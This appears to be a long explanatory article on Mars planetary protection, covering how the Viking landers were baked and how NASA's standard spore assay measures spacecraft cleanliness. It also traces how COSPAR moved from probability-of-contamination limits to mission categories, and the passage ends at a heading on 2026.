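NASA cleaned the landers thoroughly before baking them, because fewer microbes at the start meant less time in the oven. Suppliers and the main contractor, Martin Marietta, heated components to kill microbes inside solid parts. Technicians then assembled the landers in cleanrooms and cleaned the surfaces regularly. They took about 250 samples from each lander at each of six stages. According to the National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars*, the samples showed an average of fewer than 300 spores per square metre and fewer than 300,000 in total on each lander's exposed surfaces.

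Workers then sealed each lander in a bioshield made of coated fibreglass cloth 0.13 millimetres thick, supported by aluminium tubes. The insulation the landers needed for the cold Martian nights would have slowed the heat reaching the middle, so the outer parts would have been heated for far too long while the inside warmed up. Engineers therefore pumped hot nitrogen through the interior, and the landers' nuclear power sources supplied more heat.

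Each lander had to be held at 111.7°C for 30 hours, counted from when its coldest contaminated point reached that temperature. With warming and cooling, one lander took just over 43 hours and the other almost 50. The 40 hours given in *On Mars* was the planned figure. Some parts of one lander reached 116°C. Wolfson recalls that the hardware engineers wanted no extra heat, while the people protecting Mars and the biology experiment wanted the full amount, which left very little room for error.

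The biology package had already spent 54 hours at 120°C. Its science team demanded less than a 1 in a million chance of contamination. The team assumed that any Earth microbe that got inside would certainly grow, since the instrument contained nutrients to grow microbes.

After baking each lander, NASA loaded its fuel through sterilized lines. The fuel, hydrazine, is poisonous to microbes. Filtered gas kept the pressure inside the bioshield higher than outside, so any leak would flow outwards, and the shield's cap stayed on until the spacecraft had left the atmosphere.

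Baking leaves the molecules of dead microbes behind, so the landers needed separate chemical cleaning, with a limit of one part per million of Earth material in any Martian sample. NASA also purified the fuel after tests showed that the exhaust contained hydrogen cyanide, which can take part in the chemistry of amino acids.

### The arithmetic of heat killing

Engineers describe dry-heat microbial reduction with a D-value, the time at a given temperature that cuts the number of surviving spores tenfold. If N₀ spores go into the oven, the number left after t hours is:

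N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

The National Academies credit the Viking baking with a ten-thousandfold reduction. That is four tenfold reductions in 30 hours, or one every 7.5 hours (the D-value). A lander that started with 300,000 surface spores would have 30,000 after 7.5 hours, 3,000 after 15 hours, 300 after 22.5 hours and 30 after 30 hours.

Nobody counted those last 30 spores. Engineers inferred them from the known heat resistance of *Bacillus subtilis*, the test bacterium.

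According to NASA's figures, heat takes ten times as long to achieve a given reduction in microbes at 104°C as at 125°C. If the same relationship holds up to 135°C, Viking's final baking of 30 hours at 111.7°C was equivalent to only about 2.3 hours at 135°C. That is roughly a tenth of the 24 hours at 135°C that NASA had planned on in the 1960s, although many of Viking's components had already been treated at higher temperatures.

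The formula also assumes that all spores are equally resistant to heat. *ATCC 29669 Spores Show Substantial Dry Heat Survivability* (2008) describes a strain of *Bacillus* from the cleanrooms where workers assembled Viking. Its spores were thirty times as resistant to dry heat as a standard test spore.

Suppose ordinary spores have a D-value of 1 hour, the tough strain has one of 30 hours, and 300 of the 300,000 spores on a lander are tough. After 30 hours the ordinary spores are all dead, and the tough ones have fallen from 300 to 30. The total is again 30, but cutting it to 3 would now take another 30 hours, not 7.5. The number of survivors then depends almost entirely on how many tough spores were there at the start. Wolfson says that Viking's planners knew about these "hardy organisms" and allowed for them.

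Thirty survivors would have far exceeded the limit that COSPAR set in 1964, a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one organism aboard. Reaching that limit from 300,000 spores takes between nine and ten tenfold reductions, or about 71 hours of heating at a D-value of 7.5 hours. Viking could comply with less heat because the newer limit accounted for how unlikely the survivors were to grow.

If all 30 surface spores got out alive on Mars, each with a 1 in a million chance of growing, the chance of contamination would be about 3 in 100,000, below the permitted 1 in 10,000. For an unbaked lander, the chance would be about 3 in 10, far above the limit. But if each spore's chance of growing were 1 in a billion, the unbaked lander's figure would fall to 3 in 10,000. A modest allowance for spores that die on the way or never leave the spacecraft would bring that within the limit.

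Before launch, NASA discussed cutting the growth estimate to 1 in a billion. According to Wolfson, the project's studies found that protecting Mars would then no longer require baking the lander. Managers decided to bake it anyway to protect the biology experiment, and NASA left the estimate unchanged. Protecting the experiment was therefore enough reason to bake the lander, even in the strictest case of forward protection on record.

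### What the landers found

The biology instruments ran self-checks before taking any soil and detected no contamination. NASA took this as a sign that sterilizing the biology package had worked, though it is little evidence about the rest of the lander.

The landers found strongly oxidizing chemicals and no detectable organic compounds in the soil. Viking scientists concluded that Earth organisms could not grow within a few centimetres of the surface anywhere between the polar caps. They expected deeper soil to be too cold for growth. In the northern hemisphere, they estimated a maximum temperature of −35°C at a depth of 4 centimetres and −50°C at 24 centimetres, while the lowest confirmed temperature for growth on Earth was then −15°C. Both estimates are also below the more cautious threshold of −28°C that COSPAR now uses.

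In 1978 a committee of the Space Science Board turned these findings into new upper limits on the chance of growth:

| Part of Mars | Chance that an Earth organism would grow |
|---|---|
| Outside the polar caps, top 6 centimetres | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| Outside the polar caps, deeper | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| Polar caps | Less than 1 in 10 million |

The limit for the surface is 10,000 times lower than the value NASA had used for Viking. But it is only 30 times lower than the board's 1970 estimate, made before either lander had flown, and the other two limits are higher than that estimate. Much of the apparent fall therefore came from dropping the safety margin NASA had added.

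The committee was reluctant to give any numbers, and later advisers called them subjective. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, estimates of the chance of growth varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978.

The committee also advised that the first exploratory landers in a region outside the polar caps did not need a final baking. It did not object to sterilizing them if this cost nothing extra and did not affect the science. Missions to search for life would still follow Viking's procedure.

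### The 1992 advice

COSPAR replaced its general probability limit with mission categories in 1984. In 1990, with new Mars landers in prospect, NASA asked the National Research Council how clean they should be. The Council's 1992 answer, which appears in the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, was that landers with instruments to look for living Martian organisms should be sterilized at least as thoroughly as Viking. Other landers should be as clean as Viking was before baking, but would not need sterilization.

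The advisory group unanimously judged the chance that microbes from Earth would grow on Mars to be "so small as to be of no consequence". It relied on a 1991 NASA workshop, whose participants thought that liquid water was unlikely to exist on Mars and that a suitable microbe was unlikely to reach any place where it did.

The group was more worried about experiments. By 1992 laboratory techniques could detect a single cell, so even dead microbes from an earlier lander could produce false evidence of life in a later lander's experiments. The group expected some contamination around every unsterilized spacecraft and warned against searching for life at such a site afterwards. This is a drawback of the easier rule, because each unsterilized lander makes a small patch of Mars unsuitable for that search.

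The group also wanted to stop calculating the probability of contamination, arguing that multiplying so many uncertain numbers gives a meaningless answer. As an example, it took the 1978 limit on the probability of growth at the surface, 1 in 10 billion, and allowed for microbes that die on the journey or never touch the soil. This gave each microbe aboard about a 1 in 100 trillion chance of contaminating Mars. A lander could then carry 100 billion microbes, or 100,000 per square centimetre on a spacecraft with a surface of 100 square metres, and stay within COSPAR's old limit of 1 in 1,000.

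Calling a probability both negligible and impossible to estimate is a little odd. Both can be true if the probability is very low under any reasonable assumption, but the group admitted that it did not know the full range of environments on Mars. Its cleanliness standard still left considerable room for error. A lander with 300,000 microbes carries about 300,000 times fewer than the example would permit, so the growth estimate would have to be too low by about that factor for the lander to exceed the old limit. The real margin is smaller because a count of 300,000 spores leaves out most of the other microbes aboard.

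### The limits for Categories IVa and IVb

COSPAR accepted the advice and, according to the National Academies, refined its Mars rules in 1994, splitting landers into Category IVa and the life-seeking Category IVb. COSPAR's 2026 policy sets these limits:

| Spores on the landed spacecraft | Category IVa | Category IVb |
|---|---|---|
| Average per square metre of surface | 300 | 300, before sterilization |
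| Total on surfaces | 300,000 | 30, after sterilization |
| Total including joints and the insides of parts | 500,000 | 500,000 |

A Category IVb team can apply the limit of 30 to the whole lander, or only to the equipment that collects, moves and analyses samples if it keeps that equipment from being recontaminated. It can also use a limit based on the sensitivity of its instruments. As with Viking, the 30 is calculated from a reduction of at least ten-thousandfold. According to the policy, the figure takes hardy organisms into account.

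The Category IVa numbers come only indirectly from the "probability-based approach" to which COSPAR attributes them. Viking's engineers worked to a probability limit, but the 1992 group rejected such calculations. It instead recommended the level that Viking's technicians had reached by cleaning in 1975, although nobody had shown that 300,000 spores were safe for Mars and 3 million were not.

Later landers without life-detection instruments have met the limit easily. Mars Pathfinder, launched in 1996, carried about 29,000 spores, or 15 per square metre. The Curiosity rover averaged 22 per square metre, according to *Application of the ATP assay to rapidly assess cleanliness of spacecraft surfaces*. Big Think's *How Sterile Do Mars Spacecraft Really Have To Be?* puts the cost of Curiosity's planetary protection at less than $10 million out of a total of $2.5 billion, or under 0.4 percent.

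Dry heat remained in use for individual parts. Engineers baked the parachutes and airbags of the Spirit and Opportunity rovers because they could not wipe them with alcohol. For Beagle 2, a 2003 British lander that did carry life-detection instruments, workers sterilized some parts with heat and more delicate ones with gamma rays, gas plasma or alcohol. They then assembled the lander in an especially clean room, so they did not have to bake it whole.

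### Two sites and a whole planet

The landers sampled a few square metres of Mars, no deeper than 6 centimetres, in summer and early autumn. That seems like very little evidence for relaxing the rules for the whole planet.

Viking scientists had reasons to generalize from the two landing sites to the rest of Mars. The sites were far apart but gave similar results. The oxidants probably came from reactions involving the atmosphere, which covers the whole planet, and infrared maps from orbit showed no unusually warm places. By 1992 the main argument was the scarcity of liquid water, which did not depend on the soil at either site.

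The failure to detect organic compounds was weaker evidence, because the instrument was not sensitive enough to rule out a sparse population of microbes. The Viking scientists acknowledged that the infrared maps could also have missed small warm areas. In 1994 the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, published opposing articles on what Viking had shown about life on Mars. The Society concluded in its magazine that there was "no consensus yet on what should be done".

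The scientists had learned enough from evidence about typical Martian ground to make a good case for sending an ordinary lander there unbaked. They had much less evidence about unusual places, such as a warm spot or a pocket of brine, where a microbe would have its best chance of surviving. Under the 1990s rules, how clean a lander had to be depended on whether it was looking for life, regardless of where it was going. Until COSPAR added Category IVc for such places in 2002, a geology mission could therefore have drilled into the most habitable place on Mars with 300,000 spores aboard.

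## Counting spores: how a spacecraft's cleanliness is measured

The spore limits for Mars landers depend on one laboratory test, the NASA standard spore assay. Viking's scientists developed it in the 1970s, and laboratories still follow much the same procedure. Because COSPAR defines a spore by this test, only bacterial spores that grow on the test's nutrient jelly count towards the limit.

### From a swab to a colony

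NASA's 2024 handbook on planetary protection describes the test in six steps:

1. A technician rubs a moist cotton swab over up to 25 square centimetres of the spacecraft, or a damp polyester wipe over 0.1 to 1 square metre, covering the area in three directions.
2. In the laboratory, the technician shakes the swab in 10 millilitres of water, or the wipe in 200 millilitres of rinse solution. Two minutes in an ultrasonic bath loosen more microbes.
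3. The liquid spends 15 minutes at 80°C, which kills most microbes that are not spores. A thermometer in an identical container shows when to start the clock.
4. The technician mixes part of the liquid with warm tryptic soy agar, the nutrient jelly, in Petri dishes. The minimum is 8 of the 10 millilitres for a swab and 50 of the 200 for a wipe.
5. The dishes stay at 32°C for 72 hours.
6. The technician counts the colonies and treats each as one spore. Extra counts at 24 and 48 hours help because colonies can merge. In NASA's example, only eight of 12 colonies are still visible as separate spots at the end.

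For every ten swabs or six wipes, the technician waves a clean one through the air and processes it like the rest. If colonies grow from it, some of the contamination came from the sampling. A sample with a known number of spores shows whether spores can grow on the agar.

### From colonies to spores per square metre

To get a density, engineers divide the number of colonies by the area they have effectively examined:

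B = N ÷ Σ(a × f × e)

Here B is the number of spores per square metre and N is the total number of colonies. For each sample, a is the area rubbed, f is the fraction of the liquid that went into the dishes, and e is the fraction of spores that the swab or wipe picked up and released.

Suppose a team takes 40 swabs of 25 square centimetres and 10 wipes of half a square metre, and assumes that both recover half the spores. The swabs cover an effective area of 40 × 0.0025 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 square metres, and the wipes cover 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 square metres. If four colonies grow, the density is 4 ÷ 0.665, or about 6 spores per square metre. For hardware with 200 square metres of surface, that makes about 1,200 spores. Each colony adds about 300 spores to the estimate.

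The estimated spore count depends heavily on the recovery fraction, the share of spores that a swab picks up. Viking 1's samples gave 160 spores per square metre before baking, but engineers doubled the figure because they thought swabs recovered only half. The handbook puts the corrected average at 317, slightly above the limit of 300 that later landers had to meet, although the National Academies describe Viking's average as below 300.

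A single swab also provides little information. With the fractions above, it effectively samples a thousandth of a square metre. On a surface at the limit of 300 spores per square metre, it would pick up 0.3 countable spores on average and show no colonies about three times in four. Ten such swabs would all show no colonies only about 5 percent of the time.

According to NASA's handbook, more than 85 percent of samples from a typical spacecraft yield no colonies. In the last sampling of Europe's ExoMars 2016 spacecraft, no sample yielded any. *Microbial biodiversity assessment of the European Space Agency’s ExoMars 2016 mission* describes this as reaching the method's detection limit, which does not mean the spacecraft was sterile.

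Engineers then have to decide what count to assign when a group of samples yields no spores. For NASA's Perseverance rover, they counted one spore for each such group, according to Cooper, Shirey and colleagues (2022), in *Mars 2020 Mission Planetary Protection Implementation and Lessons Learned*. This is cautious, but it gives smaller groups higher estimates. With the fractions in the example, four empty swabs would give 250 spores per square metre and 40 would give 25, even if the hardware were equally clean. Cooper and colleagues instead recommend a Bayesian method, which would combine new samples with what engineers already know about similar hardware and could give a range of likely values.

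### A figure for the whole spacecraft

Engineers sample only part of a spacecraft because sampling costs money and they can't reach every surface. They also have to account for spores trapped in joints and inside solid materials. Where they have no measurements, they use assumed spore densities from NASA's technical standard, and some of these appear below. ISO 7 and ISO 8 are cleanroom grades, and ISO 7 allows fewer airborne particles.

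| Part | Assumed number of spores |
|---|---|
| Surface made in an ISO 7 cleanroom with biological controls | 50 per square metre |
| Surface made in an ISO 8 cleanroom with biological controls | 1,000 per square metre |
| Surface made in an ISO 8 cleanroom with particle controls only | 10,000 per square metre |
| Surface made in an ordinary factory | 100,000 per square metre |
| Inside electronic components | 3 to 150 per cubic centimetre |
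| Inside non-metallic material, on average | 130 per cubic centimetre |

These assumptions can easily make up most of the total. SAE's *Employing a Grinding Technology to Assess the Microbial Density for Encapsulated Organisms* (2012) gives 30 spores per cubic centimetre as the usual figure for materials such as adhesive, insulation and paint. At that density, 17 litres of material would use up a lander's entire allowance of 500,000 spores. Engineers can instead grind up a sample and measure the spores inside, but this destroys the sample.

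Perseverance's parachute came from an ordinary factory, so five square metres of its fabric would have used up the same allowance. Early tests on a similar parachute suggested that the actual number of spores might be orders of magnitude lower, according to *Applied Approach for Assessing Bioburden of the Mars 2020 Parachute Assembly*. The team sampled the parachute, then baked it for five hours at 125°C to cut the number of spores a thousandfold.

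Cooper and colleagues count 11,601 swabs and 2,543 wipes across the whole mission, about three times as many samples as for the Curiosity rover. Only 45 percent of the samples counted towards the spacecraft's spore total, and most of the others came from the building and equipment. *Planetary Protection Implementation and Verification Approach for the Mars 2020 Mission* reports a final total of 373,000 spores, about 25 percent below the limit of 500,000. The landed hardware accounted for only 38,600 of them.

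Since the total includes joints and the insides of materials, much of it may reflect assumed densities and not spores that anybody counted.

### From spores to harm

Assessing contamination risk from a spore count requires a chain of further estimates. The first is how many other microbes accompany each spore. Under its standard, NASA assumes ten active microbes per spore on surfaces. The Space Studies Board used 50,000 living cells per spore. *Clean room microbiome complexity impacts planetary protection bioburden* (Hendrickson, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements from 150 to 12,000, depending on the method, in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory cleanroom where Perseverance was later built.

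These ratios imply that Perseverance landed with between 390,000 and 1.9 billion other microbes in addition to its 38,600 spores. The measured ratios narrow the range to between 6 million and 460 million, but they come from a cleanroom and may not hold for a spacecraft that technicians have cleaned repeatedly.

*Shock-Impacts and Vibrational g-Forces Can Dislodge Bacillus spp. Spores from Spacecraft Surfaces* estimates that the flight to Mars kills between 90 and 99.9 percent of the microbes aboard. Sunlight on Mars should then quickly kill most of the survivors on exposed surfaces. In an experiment high in Earth's stratosphere, where conditions resemble those on Mars in some ways, eight hours of exposure killed more than 99.9 percent of the spores of an unusually resistant cleanroom strain (*Stratosphere Conditions Inactivate Bacterial Endospores from a Mars Spacecraft Assembly Facility*).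 The evidence for rapid killing is therefore good for sunlit surfaces but weak for the inside of the spacecraft, where some microbes may live for decades. According to NASA, embedded spores also resist heat about ten times as well as those on surfaces.

The chance of growth is much less certain, and a spore count can't reduce that uncertainty. Growth also might not cause harm, which the National Academies' *Considerations for Reducing Bioburden Requirements* (2021) describes as confusing a future search for life. A colony could do that if it spread, but might never do so if it stayed beneath an abandoned lander. The count therefore mainly helps estimate how many microbes leave Earth, and assessing the later steps toward harm requires separate evidence or a model of how contamination spreads.

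### Microbes that do not grow in the test

Hendrickson and colleagues took 98 samples from the floor of the JPL cleanroom over six months in 2016, before workers began building Perseverance's subsystems there. They grew colonies with a slightly modified version of the standard test and identified 130 from 16 genera. DNA sequencing of the same samples detected 51 more genera.

To focus on living bacteria, the researchers treated part of each sample with a dye that enters damaged cells and blocks the copying of their DNA. They still found 54 genera, of which 46 (about 85 percent) do not form spores, though the share of cells may be different. One of the most persistent genera was *Acinetobacter*, which forms no spores and so would normally die in the heat step.

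A 2011 comparison found DNA from more than 100 kinds of microbe in spacecraft samples that had produced no colonies. It also found no significant correlation between the spore count and the diversity of bacteria. Some of that DNA may have come from dead cells, and the number of kinds does not show how many microbes were present. But the result makes it hard to treat an empty dish as evidence that a surface has few of the microbes that the spore count misses.

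Another weakness of the test is that its growing conditions are unlike those on Mars. The dishes provide oxygen, plenty of food and the warmth of a hot summer's day, while Mars is cold and has almost no oxygen. The test may therefore miss microbes that grow slowly in the cold without oxygen, while easily counting those that need a lot of oxygen and are less likely to grow on Mars. It may also miss living cells that are dormant but aren't spores, because they may not survive the heat step or start growing within three days.

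Cleanrooms probably make the problem worse. Regular cleaning, dry air and a lack of food kill most microbes that get in, so those that survive tend to be unusually tough. Some form spores, like the heat-resistant *Bacillus* from Viking's cleanrooms, and the test can count those. But fungal spores from NASA cleanrooms have also proved hardy, and engineers based the rules on bacterial spores.

### Why agencies still use it

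The test needs only ordinary laboratory equipment, such as water baths, Petri dishes and an incubator. It produces a number that an engineer can compare with a limit, and the controls show when something has gone wrong. The European version is nearly the same but allows a second type of agar (*Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest*), and NASA accepts results from either.

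Keeping the same counting method also allows rough comparisons over fifty years, which a new method could not offer at first. Viking 1 had about 254,000 spores on its surfaces before baking, while Curiosity's landed hardware had about 56,400 and received no final baking. The comparison is not exact because the share of spores recovered depends on the equipment. The ultrasonic baths specified in older NASA handbooks may no longer match those on sale, so laboratories now have to show that their own baths work well enough.

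If heat has killed nearly all the spores on a component, it has probably killed nearly all the less hardy microbes too. This is a good reason to use spores to check whether heat treatment worked, but a weaker reason to use them to estimate everything living on a spacecraft that hasn't been heated.

The test's main practical drawback is that it takes three days, so engineers screen hardware with faster tests. One of these uses a firefly enzyme to make light from ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy. NASA does not accept its result as an official count, partly because spores contain very little ATP.

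### Reading the DNA instead

Metagenomics means sequencing all the DNA in a sample and matching it to known organisms. It can detect microbes that will not grow in a dish and may identify genes that would help them survive on another world. *Metagenomic Methods for Addressing NASA's Planetary Protection Policy Requirements on Future Missions* (2023) finds the spore test suitable for some Mars missions but not enough on its own for missions that return samples or search for life, where DNA from dead cells also matters.

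Perseverance's team took 1,122 samples for a genetic inventory, separate from its spore counts. NASA's standard accepts genomic methods to help control microbes on a spacecraft, but it still requires the standard test or its European equivalent for counting spores.

The greatest difficulty is that detecting DNA does not show that a cell is alive. The dye that Hendrickson and colleagues used helps, but an intact cell may still be unable to grow. The dye also leaves less DNA to study. Of the 98 floor samples, 92 gave enough sequence data without the dye, but only 61 did with it.

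Laboratory contamination is also a problem, because a spacecraft sample may contain fewer than 1,000 cells and the chemicals used to extract DNA can also contain DNA. Hendrickson and colleagues found seven bacterial sequences in every one of their control samples, which should have contained none. In its handbook, NASA therefore asks laboratories to process blanks and artificial mixtures of known microbes alongside the real samples.

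In November 2024, NASA's Ames Research Center held a workshop on whether metagenomics was ready. According to *Metagenomics in Spaceflight* (Cowing, 2026), the participants wanted shared reference samples, standard procedures and models that turn the results into estimates of risk. They saw the method as a complement to the spore test.

### When the test becomes the rule

Viking's scientists counted spores because they planned to bake the landers, and spores were the microbes most likely to survive. The count helped them work out how long to bake. According to the handbook, spores are also easy to work with in a laboratory. Engineers kept counting spores even for later landers that did not go through the final baking.

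Since then, engineers have had to get below a number that is only loosely related to the risk. A team can lower its official total by taking more swabs, or by replacing an assumed density with a measured one, without making the spacecraft any cleaner. Both methods are legitimate because they add evidence. But a spacecraft could carry a large population of *Acinetobacter* to Mars and still pass, while a few tough spores in a small group of samples might force the team to clean a component again.

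Perseverance's team doesn't seem to have exploited these gaps, since it treated counts of zero as above zero and also collected a genetic inventory. The more serious problem is that the limit has become hard to replace. Nobody has worked out what DNA result would correspond to 300,000 spores, and the ratio of spores to other microbes varies widely, which suggests that no single conversion exists. To set a DNA-based limit, COSPAR would have to decide which organisms matter on Mars and how many of them are acceptable.

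## From probability limits to mission categories, and back to probability for Mars

In the 1960s and 1970s, before it adopted spore limits, COSPAR capped the chance of contaminating a planet, and engineers had to work out how clean a spacecraft must be to stay under the cap. COSPAR dropped that approach in 1984, largely because one number in the calculation was little better than a guess. In 2026 both NASA and COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection moved to bring back the probability cap for Mars.

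### The chain of factors

To estimate a mission's probability of contamination, engineers multiplied the number of microbes aboard by the chance of each step a microbe would have to complete. The National Academies give one common form of the calculation:

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g

- **N₀** is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before any sterilization.
- **R** is the fraction that sterilization leaves alive, or 1 if there is none.
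- **P_S** is the chance that an organism survives the flight and the entry.
- **P_I** is the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, which is 1 for a successful lander.
- **P_R** is the chance that an organism gets out of the spacecraft.
- **P_g** is the chance that an organism, once out, grows.

The formula has no separate factor for reaching a habitable spot, so P_g has to include the chance of that too. Strictly, the formula gives the average number of organisms that grow, which is almost the same as the probability of contamination when that number is far below 1.

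Today's limit allows an unbaked lander to carry 300,000 spores on its surfaces. If 1 spore in 10 survived the journey and 1 in 100 of the survivors escaped the lander, it would release 300,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 300 live spores. Both fractions are the highest values in a sample calculation that the National Academies published in 1992. Whether the released spores contaminate Mars then depends on whether they grow there.

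| Chance that a released spore grows | Origin of the estimate | Chance that the lander contaminates Mars | Compared with a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Sagan and Coleman, 1960s | About 95 in 100 | 9,500 times over |
| 1 in 10,000 | Space Science Board, 1970, extreme upper value | 3 in 100 | 300 times over |
| 1 in 1 million | NASA's value for Viking | 3 in 10,000 | 3 times over |
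| 3 in 1 billion | Space Science Board, 1970, best estimate | 9 in 10 million | 110 times under |
| 1 in 10 billion | Space Science Board, 1978, for the surface | 3 in 100 million | 3,300 times under |

The lander is the same in every row. With the first growth estimate it would need long baking, and with the last it could carry thousands of times more spores and still comply. If the chances of survival and release were each ten times lower, the first answer would fall to about 3 in 100 and the others by a factor of about 100, whereas the growth estimates differ by a factor of 100 million.

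Engineers can also improve their figures for the other steps by exposing microbes to vacuum and radiation in a laboratory and by using records of how often spacecraft crash. But the National Academies found "little scientific basis" for estimating the probability of growth.

### Where the 1978 estimate came from

The Space Science Board's 1970 study listed the conditions that a spot on Mars would need, all at about the same time, for microbes from Earth to grow there. They included a temperature of at least 0°C for half an hour a day, very damp conditions, nutrients and shelter from ultraviolet light. The board's best estimate of the probability of growth was 3 in a billion, but it allowed up to a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true value was above 1 in 10,000, which is more than 30,000 times the best estimate.

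After Viking, another of the board's committees had to produce a new figure. According to the National Academies' *Excerpts from the 1978 Report*, the committee thought it extremely unlikely that Mars had any oases where Earth life could grow. But it knew of "no quantitative basis" for turning "extremely low" into a number. COSPAR's policy required a number, so the committee "reluctantly" multiplied six guesses:

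| Condition for growth near the surface | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| There is liquid water, and it is not too salty | Less than 1 in 100 |
| The organism survives repeated freezing and thawing | Less than 1 in 10 |
| It avoids lethal ultraviolet light | Less than 1 in 10 |
| The right organic compounds are present in the right amounts | Much less than 1 in 100 |
| There are no powerful oxidants | Much less than 1 in 1,000 |
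| The organism can live without oxygen | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 billion, but that is right only if the conditions are independent, and at least two of them are not. The committee took the lack of organic compounds as a sign of how powerful the oxidants were, so a spot without oxidants would be more likely than average to contain organic compounds. If it were certain to contain them, the estimate would rise a hundredfold, to 1 in 100 million. The words "much less than" leave some room for this, though an unknown amount.

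Multiplying a long chain of factors also tends to give a small answer. The board's estimate for Jupiter and Saturn fell from 1 in 10 million in 1974 to less than 1 in 100 trillion in 1976. A factor of 1,000 came from requiring that a microbe complete its life cycle while floating in the atmosphere, which the earlier estimate had not specified. The condition is sensible, since no known Earth organism does this, but a committee that thinks of one more obstacle will get a lower number even if it has learned nothing new about the planet.

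NASA could act on these figures at once. The 1978 committee concluded that the two unsterilized Viking orbiters could go as low as 300 kilometres above Mars without breaking COSPAR's limit, even though 1 to 10 percent of the microbes inside them might still be alive.

Later specialists mostly thought the 1978 figures were cautious. *Planetary protection issues for the MESUR mission*, the record of NASA's 1991 workshop, reports a "virtually unanimous" view that they were about right or should be lower. That is decent evidence that growth on Mars is very unlikely, but engineers can't use it to decide whether the probability should have 7 zeros or 10.

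### Categories instead of a calculation

Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981), in *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*, pointed out that because growth estimates were low, the formula no longer required any precautions for the outer planets, though COSPAR and the Space Science Board still wanted cleanrooms for missions there. Each new project had to negotiate its own requirements and parameter values, and many asked for waivers. A mission's share of the permitted risk depended on a forecast of how many missions would follow. The formula also did not account for organic material in the spacecraft, which cannot grow but can still cause false instrument readings.

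Barengoltz and his co-authors, most of them at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed removing the probability of contamination from the basic policy. Requirements would instead depend on a mission's target and type, which would place it in one of the five categories that COSPAR still uses. NASA revised its policy along these lines in 1982, as the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) recounts. Donald DeVincenzi and colleagues proposed the scheme to COSPAR, which adopted it at Graz in 1984. The new text, which Stabekis reproduces, dropped the "basic probability of one in one thousand" and called for controls "in accordance with a specified range of requirements".

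This meant much less work for most missions. The old policy had required biological tests for every mission except those to the Sun and Mercury. Under the proposal, only missions to Mars and missions returning to Earth would need them. A Venus radar orbiter or a comet probe would only have to file documents.

The duties were also easier to check than a probability, because a reviewer can find out whether a team used a cleanroom, counted its spores and kept the lander sealed, but not whether P_g is 1 in 10 billion. The National Academies' advisers, who rejected the probability calculation in 1992, called the categories "a significant step forward".

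The drawback was that the main policy no longer stated how much risk was acceptable. A spore limit still implies a level of acceptable risk, as the National Academies noted in 2006. In the example above, 300,000 spores meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if each released spore has less than about a 1 in 3 million chance of growing. The categories did not require anyone to state or defend that figure.

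This made the rules slower to respond to new evidence. If scientists learned that growth was 100 times more likely than they had thought, the number of spores permitted under the formula would fall to a hundredth, but a fixed limit changes only when a committee revises it. The old cap also covered all missions together, whereas under the categories each new lander gets its own full allowance.

The loss was smaller than it sounds, because a stated risk that may be wrong by a factor of a million guarantees very little. But the formula did make the assumptions easier to challenge. Critics in the 1960s could see that Sagan and Coleman had assumed 667 landers because the calculation required them to state the number. The 300,000-spore limit has far fewer stated assumptions to challenge.

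### Limits on hitting Mars

COSPAR kept probability limits for events that engineers know how to estimate, mainly spacecraft crashes. Under COSPAR's 2026 policy, a Mars orbiter team can comply by showing that the chance of any part hitting Mars is at most 1 percent in the first 20 years after launch and at most 5 percent in the next 30. Alternatively, it can build the orbiter as clean as a Category IVa lander, in which case the policy sets no limit on the chance of a crash.

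The two percentages combine to almost 6 percent over 50 years, about 2,000 times the limit COSPAR set in 1964 for unsterilized flybys and orbiters. The limit for the launch rocket is far stricter, at 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. Engineers can meet it fairly easily by aiming the rocket slightly away from Mars and letting the spacecraft correct its own course after separation.

MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that reached Mars in 2014 to study its upper atmosphere, met planetary protection requirements by carrying few enough spores at launch. NASA lost contact with it on 6 December 2025, and Benardini and colleagues reported the following month that its teams were still trying to regain contact. Without contact, nobody can raise MAVEN's orbit or choose where it comes down. This doesn't affect its compliance, because the spore count cannot rise after launch.

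A team that relies on its orbit has to consider such failures more carefully. COSPAR asks it to count abnormal flight conditions as well as normal ones, so its estimate should include the chance of losing the spacecraft. But the estimate might be wrong, and the team can't do anything about that after losing contact. Cleaning the orbiter adds to the cost before launch but reduces the risk from a later failure.

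COSPAR also kept the old overall limit, under which the chance of contaminating a body during its period of biological exploration should be at most 1 in 1,000 unless the policy gives another figure. For icy worlds, COSPAR still bases the requirements mainly on a probability calculation.

### A period that restarts with every launch

Any probability of contamination needs a time limit, and COSPAR and NASA have changed theirs several times. Sagan and Coleman measured the period in experiments rather than years. NASA's 1967 policy protected a planet "until it is determined that life does or does not exist" there, which set no end date. A study that year assumed that robots would make 64 flights to explore Mars by 2000, and that people would then take over.

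In 1969 COSPAR set the protection period at 20 years, ending in 1988, and assumed 100 missions to the planets. The period is now 50 years from each launch, so Perseverance's runs until 2070. Because each launch starts a new period, protection will continue as long as countries keep sending missions to Mars.

Isaacman's directive of September 2026, which Cowing reproduced, describes NASA as working "at the close of the original 50-year PBE" (the period of biological exploration). The original fixed period was 20 years and ended in 1988. Fifty years from the Viking launches ended in 2025, which may be what Isaacman meant, but that doesn't affect later missions. COSPAR's own policy is also a little imprecise. It cites the 1969 decision for the 50-year figure, and counts the 50 years from launch on one page and from arrival on another.

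Because the period restarts, it is harder to say how much total risk the limit for each mission allows. COSPAR's 1969 figures left each mission an average risk of 1 in 100,000. If every mission may run a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten missions can use up the total of 1 in 1,000. Most missions may stay well below their limit, but somebody would have to add up the risks to know whether the total stays within 1 in 1,000.

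### The turn of 2026

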